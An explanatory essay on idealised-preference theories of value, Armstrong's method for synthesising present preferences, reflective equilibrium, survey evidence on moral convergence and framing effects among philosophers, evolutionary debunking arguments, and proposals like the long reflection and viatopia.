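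Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies with the example of a careful ice cream tasting. The organisers might have people cleanse their palates between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case leftover toothpaste affects the first taste. They could do all this without any view about which flavour should win, because they want the taster to get right what each flavour is like, not which one is best. Similarly, a woman may long to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they would be miserable together. She wants the marriage she imagines. Sobel thinks that a desire based on an accurate picture is more truly a desire for its object, and that this gives subjectivists their own reason to prefer it.

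Sobel also doubts that people idealise in order to get answers they already believe in. Someone with that aim would be unlikely to choose a method whose results are so hard to know. Enoch has since responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He had already conceded that his objection has less force against people who openly propose to revise our ordinary concept of value, and several leading subjectivists do.

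Sobel's reply justifies only a modest idealisation, in which a person gains an accurate and vivid understanding of her options. It does not justify making her calmer, kinder, more consistent or more like the person she wishes she were. Suppose a woman hopes that a colleague will fail, and wishes she did not hope for it. She may know exactly what his failure would be like, and more information will not resolve her conflict. Much of what people hope to settle by reflection consists of conflicts like this.

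### Whether one person can compare all her lives

An improved person would need to know what it is like to live as a nun and as a trader to compare the two lives. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes the ideal as a bird's-eye point of view that includes every perspective a person would have in her different possible lives, and doubts that anyone could occupy it. A nun's peace of mind may depend on never having cared about money, and someone who also remembers the thrill of trading could not feel that peace in the same way.

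Sobel gives the simpler example of a first kiss. Someone who has had several kisses can't experience another as she would have if she had never kissed anyone. We could imagine wiping her memory between lives, but she would need the memories back to compare the lives, and would then be judging the nun's life with a trader's memories.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach was unworkable. Murphy (1999) quotes another of his objections, that we value things as we do partly because of limitations that full information would remove. A parent may treasure a child's early years partly because they are so short, and an adviser with endless time might not understand why. Sobel later considered informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being available, though he did not claim to have solved these problems.

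Some subjectivists try to avoid the comparison by scoring each life separately, based on how strong the person's desires in that life are and how far the life satisfies them. No single mind then has to take in every life at once, but the nun's desires and the trader's still have to be measured on the same scale. Rosati cites Allan Gibbard for the view that comparisons between one person's possible lives are as problematic as comparisons between people. The same difficulty arose in comparing the woman who chose cake with her friend.

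A person can still compare a job in York with a job in Leeds. The objection is strongest for the alternatives that would change her most, and an idealisation that covers every life open to her has to include those alternatives.

### Who chooses the improvements

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to the view but doubts that it can identify one authoritative set of values. He points out that a being with full information would hardly be human. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines computing something no human could understand. This version thinks it would be a terrible mistake to choose a world of happy puppies instead. The original Carlsmith cannot tell whether his enhanced self has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong. Few people would ask a fully informed, galaxy-sized version of their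 dog whether to have the dog put down, and it is unclear why the human case is different.

More ordinary influences raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad arguments, but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who expects it to change her may regard it as brainwashing, though after reading it she would call it an insight. She could try to rule out anything that would persuade her regardless of its content, as a drug might. But that test might also rule out people's love of their home towns, which they develop wherever they grow up. It would also fail to rule out the novel, which persuades people because of its content.

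We therefore need a way to decide which improvements count, and the facts alone do not seem to be enough. For example, people who try to reconcile their moral principles with their intuitions have to decide how much weight to give a principle's simplicity. In physics, they could check which approach gives the right predictions, but subjectivists don't believe there is an independent answer about values to check against.

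Another option is to use whichever method of reflection the person now favours. But a person's present views about how to reflect may conflict, and this approach would put them beyond criticism. Someone who learns that her favourite method would make her stop caring about her children might reasonably give up the method.

Appealing to the views a person would have after reflection is circular, because we first need to know what kind of reflection to use. Her approving of the process afterwards isn't enough, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may be very glad of it. Ten copies of her could check each step for a thousand years, but a hundred copies might catch something that ten would miss, and Carlsmith finds no natural place to stop.

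### The same two arguments in opposite orders

Even two ordinary arguments can leave the result open. Suppose Maya has not decided whether to put her family and friends ahead of strangers. She is about to hear two arguments:

- The pond argument: she would ruin an expensive suit to save a child drowning in front of her. Distance cannot make a child matter less, so she should care about strangers as much as about anyone else.
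- The friendship argument: someone who would abandon you whenever a stranger needed slightly more help is not really your friend, so some loyalties should come before impartial concern.

Suppose we score Maya's leaning, with positive numbers for impartiality and negative numbers for loyalty. She starts at zero. An argument moves her 3 points, but only 1 if it conflicts with the way she already leans, because she then has a principle that helps her explain it away.

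Pond, then friendship: 0 + 3 − 1 = 2

Friendship, then pond: 0 − 3 + 1 = −2

If she hears about the pond first, she later dismisses her feelings about friendship as bias. If she hears about friendship first, she concludes that her duties depend on her ties and encounters with people, so a child in front of her really is different from one far away. Both views are stable, since going through the two arguments again, in either order, moves her 2 points further from zero on the side she was already on. She has the same starting point, information and way of thinking in both cases.

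One could object that Maya is biased and should give each argument its full weight, in which case the two would cancel out and leave her undecided. In a factual inquiry, this bias would be serious, because people who discount whatever contradicts their first result are less likely to find the truth. But subjectivists recognise no independent truth here for her to miss. Judging new arguments in light of principles one already accepts is also a normal part of careful thought. To say that she does it too much, we need a standard for good reflection, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

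Giving Maya both arguments at once may not help either, just as presenting the figures both ways did not solve the problem in the lung cancer experiment. We could average over all possible orders, but her average is zero, which leaves her where she started. Twenty arguments would have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and weighting them all equally would be another choice that somebody has to justify.

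The organisers of Sobel's ice cream tasting clearly should correct for order, because the taste of toothpaste interferes with what they want the taster to notice. An argument can also interfere with how someone judges the next one, but it can instead help them understand it, and Maya's numbers don't show which has happened. If she already has a firm view about which order to hear the arguments in, that is a reason to follow it. Perhaps she knows that she tends to favour her friends, and so wants to hear the case for strangers first. But this reason depends on what Maya wants now, and she might have wanted something else on another day.

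The example shows that the result of reflection can depend on the path taken, but not that it usually does. Different paths may also lead to many of the same conclusions. On either path, Maya would presumably save the child in the pond and never come to approve of torturing cats. Carlsmith thinks such limited agreement may be good enough for many purposes, and researchers could look for it without first finding a perfect procedure.

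Some people go further and recommend acting as if all good procedures agreed. They argue that if the procedures do agree, Maya gains by following them, and if they don't, no outcome is worse than any other. This is reasonable advice for someone with no firm convictions. But if Maya is already devoted to her friends, she could lose something she cares about by following a procedure that has no special authority.

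### Choosing among ideal selves

If several procedures for idealising a person are equally good, that person has several ideal selves. For example, fully informed and consistent versions of a woman who cares above all about the environment might become a marine biologist, a climate scientist, an investor in green technology or even an eco-terrorist. Information removes some options, such as drinking petrol, but it also adds options, because she would enjoy many things she has never tried. So idealisation may leave her with more acceptable lives than before.

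She could follow the ideal self who is most like her present self. But there are several ways to measure likeness, such as the number of values the two share or the strength of those values. It is also odd to give her present self this authority when the reason for idealising her was that she is often mistaken.

Another proposal is to let her ideal selves vote. Suppose that, of nine ideal selves, four rank investor first, scientist second and biologist third. Three rank biologist first, scientist second and investor third. The other two rank scientist first, biologist second and investor third. If each votes only for her first choice, the investor wins with four votes. If each gives two points to her first choice and one to her second, the scientist wins with 11 points to 8 each for the others. She would therefore have to choose a voting rule before she could know her own good. She might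 also feel no inclination to follow the result, even though subjectivists wanted a person's good to be something that could motivate her.

One published solution treats the ideal self as a kind of trustee, who looks after a person's interests and need not follow her current wishes. If she has several possible ideal selves, she should do what one of them would want her to do, the one she would choose as her guide if she could see them all. She can make this choice despite her imperfect information because every candidate is a version of her with her mistakes corrected, so whichever she chooses, she is following an informed and consistent plan. She also can't switch between plans at will. If she commits herself to science and later considers finance, her ideal selves by then will have taken into account the commitment and what she would lose by breaking it.

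The solution explains why two people with similar values might reasonably live very differently. But it still requires a limited person to survey all her ideal selves, which brings back Rosati's problem. Her choice might also depend on which self she saw first, as Maya's view depended on which argument she heard first. The solution works only if there is a definite fact about which self she would choose.

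Carlsmith thinks that people should stop looking for an ideal self to obey. He asks us to imagine someone who believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, on her view she should do whatever she would now do, but what she would now do is try to do what she should. She can escape this loop only by making a decision without trying to match a further standard. He objects that the theory makes people passive, as if their values already existed and only had to be discovered. He would treat imagined selves as advisers whom a person can trust more or less, or ignore. When a friend worried that his ideal self might turn out to be a villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self.

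If Carlsmith is right, a person can learn from research what she would think under many different conditions, but not which of those conditions should count. Her values would then be partly constructed, much as Bell and colleagues thought utilities were. Carlsmith does not fully explain what makes her choice among the conditions more than arbitrary, but he points out that it differs from picking between two identical items, because she need not be indifferent between the options.

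### Armstrong's synthesis of present preferences

Armstrong avoids relying on long reflection because he thinks people who reflect for long enough may drift or settle on a view at random. He proposes to start with a person's preferences around the present moment and combine them into a single utility function. Since we can't infer what a person wants from behaviour without further assumptions, he looks for preferences in their mental models, the simplified pictures people use to think about a situation.

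The basic unit is a partial preference, a comparison between situations that differ in only one respect, such as wanting to be rich rather than poor, or not wanting to walk down a dark alley. Each preference is weighted by how strongly the person holds it. To interpret these preferences, researchers would have to discover what her mental symbols stand for in the world, for example by finding which patterns in her brain reliably occur when she is in danger.

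Most of a person's preferences are not in their mind at any given moment, so researchers would also ask short hypothetical questions. Armstrong excludes long stories and chains of argument, because they could create the preferences they were meant to uncover. He gives less weight to answers about very unfamiliar situations, and removes or qualifies preferences that rest on factual errors.

The next step is to group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, put them on a common scale and add them up. Preferences about her preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, can then raise or lower the weights of the others. Suppose Maya has some money to spend on mending her parents' roof and helping strangers. She gives her parents' needs a weight of 5 and strangers' needs a weight of 4. If she spends most of the money on the roof, she meets her parents' needs fully, for a score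 of 1, and strangers' needs to a degree of 0.2. An even split scores 0.6 on both. The weighted sums are:

Mostly roof: 5 × 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 5.8

Even split: 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.6 = 5.4

Now suppose Maya wishes she cared more about strangers, and the wish is strong enough to raise their weight from 4 to 6. The even split then wins. It also wins if we judge each plan by its lower score, so that doing well by her parents cannot make up for neglecting strangers.

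| Method | Mostly roof | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with her original weights | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Weighted sum after her wish changes the weights | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Armstrong thinks preferences about what kind of person to be are more fragile than preferences about the world, and he suggests a smoothed version of the lower-score rule for some of them. For example, Maya might see loyalty and generosity as parts of who she is, and not want to trade one for the other.

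Armstrong aims for a utility function because it is easier to apply to new situations and less likely to change later. He accepts that many of the details are somewhat arbitrary, including how long "the present" lasts, which questions to ask, how to compare weights, and how strong a wish must be before it changes those weights. Preferences that refer to themselves, such as a wish to give less weight to all simple wishes, also cause difficulty. He hopes that most reasonable choices would lead to acceptable results, since a strong preference against some disaster would itself be part of the sum. He wants an adequate answer and does not believe an optimal one exists.

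With this method, Maya's answers don't depend on which long argument she hears first, though the order of short questions can still influence people's answers. The method also preserves her faults. Armstrong says that a bigoted or selfish person would get a bigoted or selfish utility function, except where the attitude rests on a factual error. If Maya sees moral growth as part of who she is, locking in her current values would frustrate one of them. She might also reject the result just because someone else worked it out for her.

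Even extending her preferences to new situations may require the kind of reflection that Armstrong hoped to avoid. One critic wrote that he valued positive conscious experiences but did not know how to tell which physical systems have them. Extending his preference to every possible world would require answering that question, and he thought people answer such questions by doing philosophy. Armstrong agreed that existing machine learning could not solve the problem, but classed it as one of working out what a person's symbols refer to.

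All of this assumes that researchers can say which part of a person has preferences. A complete physical description of Maya would include atoms and electrical signals, but it wouldn't identify any of them as wants. If researchers treated everything she regularly causes as one of her goals, they might conclude that she wants to emit carbon dioxide, because she breathes out. They would have to choose a less detailed model that uses human concepts, and a different model might lead them to attribute different preferences to her. Armstrong's focus on mental models deals with the breathing example, but not with a fear of flying that she would rather not have, or with the fear on a roller coaster that she partly enjoys. A better brain scan might show where each fear arises but not whether it belongs among her values.

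Armstrong accepts that he chose to count these features of the mind as preferences and that nothing in the world forces that choice. Another critic concluded that once researchers have settled on a model of Maya and a method for reading values from it, there are no further "actual" preferences to check the result against. They can still ask whether she would want them to model her that way, but her answer will be one more attitude for them to interpret.

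## Whether moral inquiry leads people to agree

Moral convergence means different people coming to the same moral view as they learn and reflect. One reason to doubt it is that Maya could reach two stable views from the same two arguments, depending on which she heard first. Another is that people start with different upbringings and convictions. But hardly anyone now defends slavery in public, though people accepted it for most of recorded history. If convergence is likely, people who care about the long-term future could leave many moral questions to wiser successors. Otherwise, those successors may reflect for centuries and still want incompatible futures.

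### How philosophers work out moral views

Most moral philosophers use a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. They compare general principles with their judgements about particular cases, revising either until the two fit. Suppose a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In a case called Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, he can stop it only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Daniel thinks diverting the boxcar is right and pushing the hiker is wrong.

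The principle "save as many lives as you can" fits Daniel's judgement about Switch but not his judgement about Push. He could drop the principle, or keep it and conclude that pushing is right after all, which philosophers call biting the bullet. He could also look for a principle that fits both judgements, such as the doctrine of double effect, according to which killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In Push, the hiker's body stops the boxcar, while in Switch the death on the side track does nothing to help the five. Daniel would then test the doctrine on new cases and might have to revise it.

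Rawls wanted people to begin with "considered" judgements, which they make when they are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry distinguishes a narrow version of the method, which only tidies up a person's initial judgements, from the wide version that most philosophers favour. In the wide version, people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. They may revise anything, including their initial convictions, though Rawls doubted that anyone could ever finish the process.

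The method does not guarantee that two people will reach the same moral views. Richard Brandt objected that being confident of a moral judgement does not make it credible. Someone who is certain that random killing is a duty might build a coherent system around that belief. Defenders of the method compare such a person to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, who can follow every procedure and still reach absurd results. When careful people disagree, T. M. Scanlon recommends finding where their reasoning diverged and asking who made the better decision there. If neither did, he thinks their views may be equally justified.

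Rawls later looked for a more modest kind of agreement, which he called an overlapping consensus. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a religious believer might all accept the same liberal political principles, each for their own reasons, and could then live under shared institutions.

### What agreement would tell us

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this. If realists are right, people who reason well are responding to the same facts, so there is some reason to expect them to reach the same beliefs. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that realism makes agreement more likely, but they doubt that people would act on what they agreed on. They expect the true moral view to strike most people as weird, because if realism is true, nothing ties morality to what people already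 want.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. Externalists think someone can sincerely believe stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal. If they are right, everyone might learn the moral truth and ignore it. Internalists think a moral belief always brings some motivation, but if they are right, people may prefer not to learn the moral truth. Moorhouse and MacAskill see hints of both problems in how people respond to appeals for charity. Some people believe they ought to give and still don't, while others would rather not hear the argument for giving.

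If anti-realists are right, morality is closer to a matter of what people want, and there is no independent truth for them to converge on. Agreement then depends on similar starting points and similar ways of reflecting. Humans might agree because they share a biology, while intelligent aliens who reason just as well might reach different views. Agreement among beings with very different origins would therefore be better evidence for realism than agreement among humans.

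A rough calculation shows how little human agreement might tell us. Suppose Priya has a credence of 50% in realism. She thinks humans would converge with probability 60% if realism is true and 40% if it is false, since they have so much in common anyway. If she then learns that they have converged, her credence in realism should become

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

She has learned even less about whether the view they share is correct, because a whole species can share a mistake. She learns less still from agreement reached under pressure. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, which was under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a revelation that prohibited polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Disagreement is also weak evidence against realism, since people can be wrong about a fact for a very long time.

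### Why people might converge

Many apparent moral disagreements are about facts. Two voters who disagree about legalising euthanasia may both want to protect vulnerable patients, and differ only over whether the law would pressure those patients to die. Other disagreements come from reasoning mistakes that people would admit if someone pointed them out. A man may oppose a vaccine because it doubles the risk of some illness, without noticing that the risk rises only from one in a million to two in a million. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect future people, advised by very capable AI systems, to make far fewer mistakes of fact and reasoning.

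History also gives some reason to hope for agreement. Over the last few centuries, prevailing views on slavery, civil rights, democracy and the position of women have moved in the same direction in many countries. Most undemocratic governments now claim to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. If people's views changed because they became wiser and better educated, we could expect this trend to continue.

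Future people may also find it easier to act on moral views they share. Someone's desire for personal comforts usually weakens as she gets richer, while her desire to help others may not. If our descendants are millions of times richer than we are, even a weak wish to do good could direct most of their spending. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this argument has some force, but point out that a person could equally want ever more galaxies for himself. They estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion in total, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Patient altruists might also gain influence by saving more than others, but patience is just as useful to someone with a misguided cause.

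### Walkers who start from the same place

Nearly everyone wants people to be healthy, prosperous and free. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that these goods are mostly instrumental: they help people get whatever else they value. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good in itself, and someone who thinks a good life means having your preferences satisfied will both want to cure malaria. But their plans will diverge once technology can give each of them exactly what they value. The hedonist's ideal life might become uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which the other would consider a poor life.

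They also think that people agree partly because they have reflected so little. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be near each other, whichever way they go. But if their directions differ by just five degrees, they will be almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles. On this comparison, present agreement reflects a shared starting point and is little evidence of where longer reflection would lead.

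The best reply is that the comparison assumes each walker keeps going in his own direction. Hikers heading for the same summit get closer together, even if they start on opposite sides of the mountain. Moral reflection might work the same way if the arguments for one view were much better than the arguments for its rivals, or if anyone who had a good experience could tell that it was good. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss both possibilities. The comparison therefore undermines one reason to expect convergence, but showing that divergence is likely would also require showing that nothing leads people to agree.

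Their argument from detail is stronger. Suppose two people become classical utilitarians, who want to maximise the balance of pleasure over pain. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical systems can feel it, and which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has yet had. If no fact settles these questions, they would have to be very lucky to choose the same answers. They could also differ over how to reflect.

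How much this matters depends on how exact the agreement has to be. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If so, two people who agree about nearly everything may each regard the other's ideal future as a huge loss. If many futures would be almost as good as the best one, agreement on health, freedom and avoiding cruelty could be enough. People who still disagreed might also do well by trading with each other.

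Moorhouse and MacAskill are equally cautious about moral progress. People today judge the past by values that history gave them, so they would probably see progress whatever had happened. Those values might be different if China had industrialised first or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Liberal values may also have spread because they help industrial economies grow, in which case the trend could end once human labour has no economic value. Some changes also look like regress, such as the growth of factory farms, which did not exist in 1900 but were killing over 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. Many of the groups that gained rights did so by protesting and persuading, which farmed animals and people who do not yet exist cannot do.

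Even if reflection led people to agree, they might refuse to act on their conclusion. Someone may suspect that after a million years of thought he would find no reason to favour his partner over a stranger, but he will probably still buy her a birthday present.

### What surveys find across countries

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether values are converging around the world, using answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they calculated every country's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured how much the averages varied between countries in each wave of the survey. The variation grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on questions about tolerance and personal freedom, and more than doubled on the acceptability of homosexuality.

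Countries' values can move in the same direction and still grow further apart. Between their first and last surveys, Australia's average score for the acceptability of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74, while Pakistan's rose from 0.10 to 0.15, so the gap between them widened from 0.35 to 0.59. On other questions they moved in opposite directions. The share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

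Much of the growing gap is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Countries within the same region have become more alike. On the seven questions where views diverged most, the spread stopped growing in the later survey waves. Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis with a fixed set of 33 countries and again found that divergence grew, so changes in which countries took part do not explain it.

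Countries may move in the same direction because some arguments persuade more people than others. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, tested this idea on 33 moral issues in 94 societies. They assume that nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, but that only some people, whom they call moral conservatives, also respond to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if arguments about harm, fairness and liberty favour it.

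Suppose 100 moral liberals accept gay marriage and 100 reject it, and opinion in the rest of society is also evenly split. Everyone hears an argument from a randomly chosen person, so 50 liberals on each side hear an argument for the opposite view. If the arguments for acceptance persuade 20% of these listeners and the arguments against persuade 10%, ten liberals switch to acceptance and five switch to rejection. Conservatives find both arguments equally persuasive, so at first equal numbers of them switch each way. But as more liberals accept gay marriage, conservatives hear the case for it more often and begin to shift toward acceptance too.

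Strimling and colleagues asked people in Greece and the United States which arguments support each side of the 33 issues, and compared the answers with decades of opinion surveys. Opinions with a larger argument advantage had gained more support worldwide, and the effect was stronger in societies that rely more on arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. This finding counts against the idea that liberal trends are only an accident of which countries became powerful. It may also help explain the divergence that Jackson and Medvedev found, because societies moving in the same direction at different speeds can grow apart for decades before the slower ones catch up. It would not explain why Pakistanis came to value obedience more.

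The theory concerns which arguments persuade people, and persuasive arguments can be bad ones. It also assumes that each side's advantage stays the same over time, which nobody has tested directly. Some norms have also become stricter. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports how appropriate 25,422 people in 90 societies rated various acts in everyday situations. People were more permissive overall than in data from twenty years earlier, but less tolerant of the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

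People's views about divorce or good manners may be weak evidence of how they would weigh happiness, suffering and population size, which matter more for the distant future. A survey could ask how many people would have to live in a utopia to make it right to create a world where 100 others suffer terribly. Someone who answers a thousand gives suffering much less weight than someone who answers a billion, and some people may say that no number is enough.

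A single answer would not show much, since people may make up a figure and may respond differently to "creating" a world than to "preserving" one. A better survey would vary the kind of suffering and the wording, then check whether the same people gave high numbers throughout. If they did, the survey would have found a real difference in values. If each person's rank changed from question to question, they might have no settled view to discover.

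### Whether philosophers agree

Philosophers have thought about ethics for longer than most people, so their views are a rough test of what reflection does. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited. The table shows the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by the character a good person would have. Objective list theorists think some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

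| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Moral realism | Realism 62%, anti-realism 26% |
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| What makes a life go well | Objective list 53%, satisfied desires 19%, pleasure or other experiences 13% |
| Diverting a trolley to save five and kill one | Divert 63%, don't divert 13% |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to save five | Push 22%, don't push 56% |
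| Eating meat in ordinary circumstances | Permissible 48%, not permissible 45% |
| Capital punishment | Not permissible 75%, permissible 18% |
| Abortion in the first trimester | Permissible 82%, not permissible 13% |

Most of these philosophers believe in moral truth, but they split almost evenly over which general theory describes it. They agree more about abortion and capital punishment than about the theories that might justify their answers. Their agreement on these issues fits Rawls's hope that people can share principles without sharing foundations, but it may also reflect their similar backgrounds. Most respondents worked in the United States, and 1,430 described themselves as analytic philosophers, the dominant tradition in English-speaking departments. Only 23% of those invited completed the survey, so the figures may not represent the profession. Bourget and Chalmers don't take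 a position on whether philosophers tend to converge on the truth.

Many of the same people had answered a survey in 2009. Over the eleven years, this group's support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points. That is a net figure, so changes of mind in opposite directions would cancel out. Still, the group was not visibly closer to agreement after a decade of further work. About 70% of those who answered a separate question thought two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

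Philosophers could still be better than other people at the judgements that go into reflective equilibrium. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented influenced professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. They tried to eliminate this effect in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruiting 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged Switch and either Push or a version in which the bystander drops the person through a trapdoor.

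Participants rated the acts from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch scored 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it followed one of the other cases. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when they saw Switch first, and 56% did when they saw it second. That group had only 99 members, so its exact figures are uncertain, but nothing suggests that specialists resisted the order effect.

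Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked participants about disasters that threatened hundreds of lives. In one, an unusual disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the descriptions counted deaths and 32% when they counted lives saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%. Half of all participants had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took roughly twice as long over the dilemmas as the others, but the wording and order of the cases influenced them just as much.

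These results matter for reflective equilibrium because Daniel's principles depend on his judgements about cases. In the 2012 study, philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect ranged from 46% to 62% depending on the order of the cases. The later study did not reproduce that result, so order effects on judgements about cases may not always carry over to principles. A minute of thought is also a poor test of what years of argument can do. Defenders of the wide method say that philosophers can learn about such biases and correct for them. That is possible in principle, but those who said they already knew about framing effects did no better in the experiment.

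Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found slightly more encouraging results for philosophers when they tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. By their strict standard, only a version of the disease problem influenced the philosophers. Laypeople also responded to whether a question mentioned the swimmers an act would save or the fisherman it would kill. But the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the philosophers' apparent advantage could be due to chance, since the researchers did not correct for running several tests.

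### Whether evolution explains moral beliefs away

Suppose Tom believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone once gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief could still be true, but Tom no longer has a good reason to hold it. Dale and Saad (2024) use a similar example in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* to introduce evolutionary debunking arguments. According to these arguments, natural selection shaped our values but does not track moral truth, so our values are unjustified, even if some happen to be correct.

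Richard Joyce thinks that people have an innate capacity for moral judgement because it helped their ancestors cooperate. If that explains why we make moral judgements, we do not need moral truths to explain them. Sharon Street argues that there is no reason to think knowing moral truths helped anyone have more children, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if natural selection had led us to them. If either is right, people could agree about morality because they share ancestors, and their agreement would not be evidence that their moral views were true.

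Other philosophers use evolution to discredit only some moral beliefs. Peter Singer argues that people recoil from Push because hitting and shoving were ways of killing during the long period in which our emotions evolved, while people have been able to kill by throwing a switch for only a century or two. He thinks this difference has no moral importance. But even if he has explained Daniel's reaction to Push, the belief that five deaths are worse than one still needs its own defence. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek think that evolution undercuts egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. Critics can ask why the reasoning behind impartial concern should be free of evolved attitudes.

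One reply to the broader arguments is that if evolution discredits moral beliefs, it may discredit many others, since it shaped all our mental abilities. Debunkers can answer that seeing predators where they really were helped our ancestors survive, whereas knowing moral truths did not. That answer works well for eyesight but less well for abstract mathematics or philosophy, including the philosophy behind the debunking argument. Dale and Saad consider arguments against all moral beliefs the least plausible kind, because it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up all those beliefs at once.

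Realists can also argue that evolution led people towards some moral truths by accident. Suppose selection favoured creatures who thought survival was usually good. If survival is usually good, selection favoured a true belief. But this reply relies on a moral belief, and the debunker has called moral beliefs into question. It may satisfy someone who already trusts some of her moral views, but it gives no independent reason to trust them.

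Street herself avoids the problem by giving up realism. As a constructivist, she thinks moral truths are whatever would follow from people's own attitudes under a certain procedure. Evolution cannot have led those attitudes away from an independent moral truth if there is none. People think about etiquette in a similar way, and nobody worries that history might have led a whole society to the wrong table manners. But constructivism brings back the problem of choosing a procedure. It also allows creatures who evolved differently to have different moral truths, so they could disagree with us about cruelty without either side being mistaken.

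## Choosing values for the long-term future while ethics is unsettled

People will probably make some decisions with very long-lasting effects before they agree about ethics. For example, they may have to decide who can settle other planets or whether companies can create conscious machines. They could try to postpone irreversible decisions. They could also decide now, by weighing rival moral theories or by letting people with different values make deals.

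### The long reflection and viatopia

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted an ambitious form of waiting, which they call the long reflection. Humanity would first reach a stable state, safe from catastrophe, and then debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, describes a version of the idea in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Everyone would agree to stop technological progress after advanced AI arrives but before anyone settles space, and people would spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy. Dai thinks they would probably need at least a hundred years.

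Governments would have to agree on which technologies to stop, catch anyone who broke the agreement, and maintain it for longer than most states have lasted. They would also have to prevent the enforcers from using their power to impose their own values. Dai doubts they could do this, because countries and companies compete and struggle to coordinate.

The world would have to be extremely safe too. If the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe were one in a thousand each year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years of reflection. To have a 90% chance of surviving a million years, it would need to reduce the yearly risk to about one in ten million.

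Waiting also harms people alive now. About 60 million people die each year, so if new technology could prevent most of those deaths, a century without it would mean billions of preventable deaths. This objection is weaker if people first use technology to become healthy and rich, and then postpone only irreversible steps such as settling other galaxies.

Even successful reflection might not change what anyone does. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare explaining the results of such reflection to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. People might also restrict the inquiry from the start, as politicians do when they choose advisers who share their worldview.

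MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, which he introduces in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A society in viatopia is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody knows what such a future would look like. A teenager who has no idea what career she wants can still see that a good education will keep her options open. MacAskill thinks a society can prepare in the same way.

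MacAskill presents viatopia as an alternative to two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but many past utopias look appalling to later generations, and ours probably would too. "Protopians", a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For example, it doesn't tell people whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

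Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too. His list, which he calls provisional, includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also includes institutions that keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, help better arguments win over time, and are stable enough that nobody could easily overturn them.

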